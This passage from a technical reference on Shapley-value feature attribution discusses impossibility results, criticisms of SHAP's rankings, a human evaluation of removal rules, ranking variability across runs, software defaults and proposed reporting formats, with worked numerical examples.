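Even a method with a uniqueness theorem may not give users the information they want. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers using an attribution score to predict the effect of a small change to an input. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

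Their result covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

A model with one input shows the problem. Let the case be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, which says nothing about the outputs on either side of 1:

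| Behaviour near $x = 1$ | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls | 0 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Rises | 5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 | −3 |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour in the neighbourhood of the input being explained, and any attribution score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

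A rule based only on the score therefore cannot reliably tell a rising model from a falling one. If a rule recognises every rising model at least 70% of the time, it recognises some falling models at most 30% of the time. Ignoring the score and answering "rising" at random 70% of the time would do as well.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the awkward models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens in about 31% of draws. But the rate depends on the baseline more than their statement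 allows. If the baseline is always 0.8, which is close to $x = 1$, the signs differ in only about 2% of draws.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and tested 20 cases per network. To find each input's true local effect, they varied it alone by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

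Part of this failure comes from how the experiment uses the scores. Its test for whether raising an input would help is whether the input's score exceeds a threshold. Take the model $f = 2x$ with an average input of 10. The SHAP value is −4 at $x = 8$ and 4 at $x = 12$, although raising $x$ raises the output equally in both cases. Someone who knew the model was linear could recover the slope by dividing −4 by −2, the input's difference from the average, but a threshold on the score can't recover it. This may also explain why integrated gradients did better when each input's baseline was its minimum than when it was its average, since no input can be below its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses scores in this way, so the experiment is good evidence against a common practice, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information.

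A weight can also have a nonzero score when small changes to it don't affect the output. Suppose the output is the smaller of $wx$ and 1, with $w = 3$ and $x = 1$. Measured against a baseline of zero, $w$ scores 1, but lowering it to 2.9 leaves the output at 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method for it. One can find out whether a model responds to an input by changing the input and rerunning the model. If the output can change no faster than the input, and it changes by 1% somewhere within a 5% change of a single input, then by their formula five random trials have a 92% chance of revealing that change. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten inputs.

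### Can SHAP rank the wrong input first?

A separate criticism is that SHAP scores can be wrong about which inputs matter at all. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a classifier with four binary inputs and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 8. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, it predicts class 1. If they differ, it predicts class 0. If both are 0, it predicts class 4 when $x_3 = 0$, class 8 when $x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 0$, and class 0 when $x_3 = x_4 = 1$.

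For the case $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees class 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any input were dropped. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are relevant here. But if all 16 input combinations are equally likely and the value function is the average class number, the SHAP values are 0 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, −0.042 for $x_3$ and −0.208 for $x_4$.

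A defender of SHAP can answer that class numbers are only labels, so their average means nothing. If we instead explain an indicator that is 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class, the scores are 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0. The problem in this example came from the choice of output to explain.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a regression tree for which that answer doesn't work. The tree outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. For the case $(1, 1)$, knowing $x_1$ is enough to determine the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with no inputs known, 1 given $x_1$, 1.25 given $x_2$ and 1 given both. Input $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so it scores 0. Input $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0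 if it comes second, so it scores 0.25.

A defender of SHAP has to argue here that SHAP and relevance measure different things. SHAP divides the gap between the average output of 0.75 and the actual output of 1, and $x_2$ affects that gap because the average includes the cases with $x_1 = 0$. Relevance concerns what would guarantee the output. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading when it disagrees with relevance, so the example shows that the two notions differ, but it doesn't show an error in SHAP's calculation. Still, many readers take a score of zero to mean that an input had no influence, and for them the criticism is fair.

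Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. In their main version, $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees the same output, or a close enough one, and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from a 1954 measure of voting power by Shapley and Martin Shubik, which credits voters for turning losing coalitions into winning ones. A less strict version fixes the inputs in $S$ and sets $v(S)$ to the share of cases that still have the same output.

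| Value of a coalition | Scores in the classifier | Scores in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0, 0, −0.042, −0.208 | 0, 0.25 |
| Share of cases with the same output | 0.375, 0.375, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| 1 if the output is guaranteed, otherwise 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The milder version is easy to run in existing software. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on all 112 possible cases of six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. The result is not a general guarantee, because *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that with four or more inputs there are yes-or-no functions for which an irrelevant input has the largest score.

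The main version guarantees that an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, but it discards the direction and size of each effect. Suppose two inputs add 300 and 2 to an output, and changing either input counts as changing the output. Each then scores 1/2. The scores are also harder to compute for some kinds of model that ordinary SHAP handles efficiently.

Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid much of the computation by checking the guarantee only against a sample of cases. They compared the resulting rankings with those from the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few inputs. When they ranked SHAP values by size, the average overlap was 0.84 for an iris flower dataset, 0.31 for a census dataset and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's results were misleading in almost all their tests.

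This conclusion assumes that their own scores are correct. Checking a guarantee against a sample also has a weakness that conditional removal shares. If no other case in the sample has the same value for an input, fixing that input automatically "guarantees" the output. Low overlap shows that the methods measure different things on realistic data, but a third measure would be needed to show which is more useful.

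### An audit with people

Usefulness to people is one such measure. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight removal rules on people who had to decide whether cases such as loan applications and card payments were risky. Most of the team works at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The study used five datasets and two kinds of model. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews.

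Each participant saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values. The display was the same for every rule. Participants then judged the case, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The table gives odds ratios for some of the rules. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same as seeing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations.

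| Replacement for absent inputs | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Values from a random row (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each value from a separate row | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Changes that would alter the prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

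No rule reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine. They do not report how often people followed the model when it was wrong, so this bias is plausible but unconfirmed. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. For the zero baseline, the data are consistent with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, so it could still moderately help or harm accuracy.

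The study also checked whether standard computer tests of explanations predict what people find useful. A deletion test removes inputs in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, and an insertion test adds them back. Other tests measure how stable the scores are, or how few inputs receive most of the credit. None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. The rule based on rows with a chosen range of outputs did best on insertion and concentrated the credit on the fewest inputs, but people found it confusing. The zero baseline did best on deletion, but people rated it the least clear.

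To produce scores within milliseconds, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate them. The estimates identified the correct top input 90% of the time for the zero baseline, but only 63% for conditional removal and 53% for the rule based on changing the prediction. So participants sometimes judged estimation errors along with the rules, which weakens comparisons between them. Estimation error doesn't as easily explain why the computer tests didn't track people's ratings. But a high rating for clarity doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a tidy explanation of the wrong input could also earn one.

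### What a test can decide

A computer test has to replace the inputs it removes, just as an attribution does. Suppose a model adds two sensor readings, which are 10 and 3 now and average 9 and 0. With a zero baseline the scores are 10 and 3, so the first sensor ranks higher. With averages as the baseline they are 1 and 3, so the second does. We can test each ranking by removing its top sensor and measuring how far the output falls:

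| Ranking | Fall if the test inserts 0 | Fall if the test inserts the average |
|---|---|---|
| From the zero baseline | 10 | 1 |
| From the average baseline | 3 | 3 |

Each ranking scores better on the test that uses its own removal rule, so we can only choose between the tests if we know what the attribution is for. Suppose we want to know which sensor failure would do the most damage. The test should then insert the value the model would receive if the sensor broke. That value is zero if a broken sensor sends zero, or the sensor's average reading if the control software substitutes it. The replacement value for a removed neuron likewise depends on the purpose.

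Other purposes call for other tests:

| Purpose | Suitable test | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lower an applicant's predicted risk | Make changes the applicant could make, and rerun the model | Which changes to recommend |
| Shrink a network | Remove the lowest-ranked parts, and retrain if the final network will be retrained | The removal rule and the ranking method |
| Find the genes behind a response to a drug | Simulate responses to known genes | The removal rule and the way to train the model |
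| Help analysts judge cases | Compare their decisions with and without each explanation | The removal rule and the display |

In each row, the purpose determines which output to explain and usually which players to use, and the test compares the remaining choices. The method that does best may not be a Shapley value. For example, an applicant would probably do better with a direct search over possible changes.

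No test can settle some disputes about attribution. In the two-player game at the start of this reference, the players produce 4 and 2 alone and 10 together. An experiment can confirm all three numbers, but it can't show that half of the extra 4 they produce together belongs to each player. That division comes from the symmetry axiom. People who need to share out a total can accept it as a fair convention, but predicting what a change would do requires only the three measured numbers.

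## How can a reader tell which attribution was computed?

Shapley scores are hard to interpret without knowing which game produced them. If the author does not name the game, a few checks can partly identify it. Some need only the scores and the model's output, while others require running the model again.

The linear model from earlier, $2x_1 - x_2$, gives an output of 2 for the customer with inputs $(3, 4)$. The analyst compared this customer with a typical one at $(2, 5)$, and the developer compared the current weights with the previous ones, $(1, 0)$.

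### Checks on the scores

The number of scores often shows what the players are. A network with 10 inputs and 5,000 weights has 10 scores if the inputs are the players and 5,000 if the weights are. If there are a few more scores than inputs, the software may have split a category into several yes-or-no columns. For the linear model, four scores would point to the joint game, but two could belong to either the inputs or the weights. The scores' names can also be ambiguous, because an author might write "income" for either the income itself or the weight on it.

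The scores have the same unit as the explained output. If that output is a probability, every coalition's value lies between 0 and 1, so no score can be above 1 or below −1. A classifier's score of 2 is therefore not on the probability scale, and is probably in log-odds. Smaller scores fit either scale, but adding them to the starting value can show which was used. Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the starting value is −1, and the model predicts a probability of 67%. The sum is 0.7, which is the log-odds of 67%. SHAP's documentation warns that the sum may not equal what the model's own prediction function returns.

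By efficiency, the scores must also add up to the output with all players present minus the output with none:

| Players | Absent players become | Output with none | Output with all | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The typical customer's inputs | −1 | 2 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Weights | The earlier weights | 3 | 2 | 3, −4 | −1 |
| Inputs and weights | The typical inputs and earlier weights | 2 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, −4.5 | 0 |
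| Inputs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, −4 | 2 |
| Weights | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6, −4 | 2 |

If we know that the author used one of these five games, a total of 3, −1 or 0 identifies the game. A total of 2 fits both games with zero baselines. Those two games give the same individual scores, $w_ix_i$, for every customer, so we would have to ask the author which one was used.

A reader learns less from the total without a short list of candidates. A baseline customer at $(1, 3)$ also has an output of −1 and gives a total of 3, but the scores are then 4 and −1. A reader also can't use the total to distinguish marginal from conditional removal, since both start from the model's average output. The check fails if a chart shows only the largest scores or if the author has converted them to percentages.

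### Checks that require running the model

An input that the model never uses scores exactly zero under fixed-baseline or marginal removal. If such an input has a nonzero score, the author probably used conditional or causal removal. Kernel SHAP can also give an unused input a small score by chance when it samples only some of the coalitions, and repeating the calculation can help reveal this.

Cases with an input of zero can help to separate inputs from weights. A first-layer weight has no effect on a case whose input is zero, so its score must be zero. For a customer with $x_2 = 0$, the weight $w_2$ scores 0 whatever its earlier value was, while the input $x_2$ scores $-1 \times (0 - 5) = 5$ against the typical customer. (With zero baselines, both are zero again.)

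A reader can also check by changing the background data. If we replace the typical customer with one at $(1, 4)$, the input scores change from $(2, 1)$ to $(4, 0)$. The weight scores against the earlier weights stay at $(3, -4)$, and the scores with zero baselines don't change either.

Pliatsika shows the effect on real data, with a model that predicts whether a Californian earns more than \$50,000. She explains the prediction for a 28-year-old federal employee with a two-year associate's degree. Education gets much more credit when the background contains only full-time federal employees with at least that degree than when it contains everyone.

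However, scores can also change by chance. Pliatsika explained the same images of handwritten digits twice, each time with a different random sample of 100 background images, and different pixels stood out. A reader who changes the background data should also rerun the original analysis to see how much the scores vary by chance.

### How much rankings vary between runs

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on four datasets. Two concern credit risk (German Credit, with 988 people, and Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000), one diabetes (392 patients), and one income (45,960 people in Virginia). On each dataset, they trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, ordinary neural networks and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. Most of their results come from Kernel SHAP with 100 background rows.

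To separate the sources of variation, they controlled two random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. In one comparison, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and changed the explainer's seed, which selects the background rows. Each comparison used five runs, giving ten pairs of explanations per case.

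Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and the explainer caused more on the two large ones. These two sources are not fully separated, because the explainer's seed does not control which coalitions Kernel SHAP samples. But on the three datasets with ten inputs or fewer, Kernel SHAP had enough runs to cover every coalition, so most of the explainer's variation there probably comes from the background rows.

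For the FT-Transformer, with the trained model held fixed, the rankings changed as follows:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with a different top input | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 49% |

On the income data, the top three inputs differed in 24% of pairs of runs, although the scores themselves changed little. The distance between two runs almost never exceeded what Hwang and colleagues would expect if a fixed amount of credit were split at random around a common pattern. When several inputs have nearly equal scores, even small changes can alter their ranking. This matters little to someone who reads the sizes of the scores, but a loan applicant who receives only the top three reasons could get a different list from the next run.

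Hwang and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom the model rates as a bad risk with 94% probability. Over five runs, the score for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh. No input was in the top three more than three times. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three inputs were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But high confidence didn't guarantee stability in general. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, some models had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

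More background data reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. With the full training data, the share fell to about zero for diabetes but was still 9–13% for the neural networks on German Credit under most sampling methods. The remaining disagreement presumably comes from the choice of coalitions, since German Credit has 16 inputs and so 65,536 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP sampled about a thousand of them.

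Another remedy summarises the background as 100 cluster centres using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows. The runs then agreed much better with each other, but not with the explanation based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from that explanation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. Cluster centres define a different comparison group, so the scores can be stable but measure something slightly different.

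Hwang and colleagues advise authors to report several runs, with the range of each input's score and rank. A reader could then also see whether a change after swapping the background data is larger than chance variation.

### What software does by default

An author who doesn't mention the background data may have left it to the software, and packages differ in what they do:

| Software | If the user supplies no background data |
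|---|---|
| SHAP's tree explainer | Uses the number of training cases that reached each leaf |
| shapiq's tree explainer | Also relies on the paths through the trees |
| Captum's Kernel SHAP | Replaces absent inputs with zero |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Calculates a baseline by clustering the input data |

If the user supplies the optional background dataset, SHAP's tree explainer switches to marginal removal, so the removal rule changes as well as the comparison group. For tabular data in general, SHAP's standard tool for replacing absent inputs samples 100 rows from any larger background dataset unless the user raises the limit. An analyst who supplies 45,000 rows could easily believe that the explanation uses them all. Another SHAP option groups correlated inputs and produces Owen values instead of ordinary Shapley values.

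shapiq is a package that also calculates interactions between players. If the user doesn't choose a class, shapiq explains class 1 of a classifier. Since Python counts from 0, this is usually "yes" in a yes-or-no model, but with more classes it may not be the class that the model predicted.

Captum is a library for explaining PyTorch networks. According to its *KernelShap* page, every number in the input is a separate player by default. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image would have 150,528 players, so the page recommends grouping them. It gives the default number of samples as 25 in one place and 50 in another, and neither is nearly enough for so many players.

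The Clarify default comes from AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*. Amazon had closed the service to new customers by August 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

In the linear example, $x_2$ scores −4 with a zero baseline and 1 with background averages of 2 and 5. Two analysts who both used default settings could therefore disagree about whether $x_2$ raised or lowered the output. All of these tools assign credit to inputs by default, so an author who reports scores for weights must have set up the game that way deliberately.

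### What authors could report

Pliatsika proposes a single definition that covers most Shapley attributions to inputs. It has five parts:

- the model $f$
- a function $g$ that turns the model's output into the explained output
- the background data $D$
- the players, with a mapping that shows which inputs each player controls
- a distribution $p_S$ for each coalition $S$, which supplies cases that combine present and absent values

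The value function is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_S}\bigl[g(f(x))\bigr],$$

and the usual Shapley formula does the rest. (The function $g$ can also take extra information. To explain a person's rank, for example, it needs everyone else's scores.) In the analyst's game, $f$ is $2x_1 - x_2$, $g$ leaves the output unchanged, $D$ contains only the typical customer, and each player controls one input. For the coalition that contains only $x_1$, the distribution always supplies the case $(3, 5)$, so $v = 6 - 5 = 1$.

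Her Shapley card is a short form that accompanies the scores and states the purpose, the case, the model, the explained output, the reference data, the players, the assumptions behind $p_S$ and any approximation. For the television show described earlier, the cards for the two explanations show that both the explained output and the reference data changed.

One objection is that a single standard configuration would be less work for readers and make models easier to compare. Pliatsika replies that it would also fix which question the attribution answers, and the reader may have a different one. We think a shared standard still makes sense within one task, such as a regulator's comparison of several lenders, as long as the card states the standard.

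Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items in their July 2026 survey. It overlaps with the card but demands more evidence:

| Information | Shapley card | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | No separate item |
| Model, case and explained output | Yes | Yes, with the training data |
| What counts as one player | Yes | Yes, with any changes made for display |
| Reference data and removal rule | Yes | Yes |
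| Approximation | Method and error | Also sample sizes, random seeds and variance |
| Axioms that the method satisfies | No | Yes |
| Tests of the scores | No | Yes |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | No | Yes |
| Weights as players | No | No |

To check the total, a reader needs the signed scores before any rescaling. If an author takes absolute values and rescales them to sum to 100%, the scores $(2, 1)$ become 67% and 33%, and $(6, -4)$ become 60% and 40%. The reader can no longer see the original totals or that the second pair had opposite signs.

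The tests include at least one check of whether the scores change when someone randomises the model or the data, one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability. Sarpong and Commey complete the checklist in one paragraph for a credit-risk model with 14 inputs and 1,000 reference rows. They warn that income and debt-to-income ratio, two of the inputs, have a correlation of 0.71, so marginal removal may understate their joint effect. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

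Neither format covers weights as players, because Pliatsika maps players to inputs, and Sarpong and Commey exclude the internal parts of networks. Pliatsika's formula would work for weights if we treated them as the inputs of another function. For our customer, that function is $3w_1 + 4w_2$, and the "background data" is a single row with the earlier weights. But an author who scores weights also has to say which version of the model supplies the absent weights, and which case or dataset stays fixed.

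### Two completed disclosures

With those additions, the analyst and the developer could report their results for the linear model like this:

| | Attribution to inputs | Attribution to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does this customer's output differ from a typical customer's? | How did retraining change this customer's output? |
| Players | $x_1, x_2$ | $w_1, w_2$ |
| Held fixed | Current weights, $(2, -1)$ | This customer's inputs, $(3, 4)$ |
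| Present players | This customer's inputs, $(3, 4)$ | Current weights, $(2, -1)$ |
| Absent players | The typical customer's inputs, $(2, 5)$ | Weights before retraining, $(1, 0)$ |
| Explained output | The model's output, in its own units | The model's output, in its own units |
| Output with no players, then all | −1, then 2 | 3, then 2 |
| Scores | 2, 1 | 3, −4 |
| Total | 3 | −1 |
| Calculation | Exact, from all four coalitions | Exact, from all four coalitions |
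| Meaning of the second score | This customer's $x_2$ is 1 lower than the typical customer's, which raises the current model's output by 1. | Retraining changed the weight on $x_2$ from 0 to −1, which lowers this customer's output by 4. |
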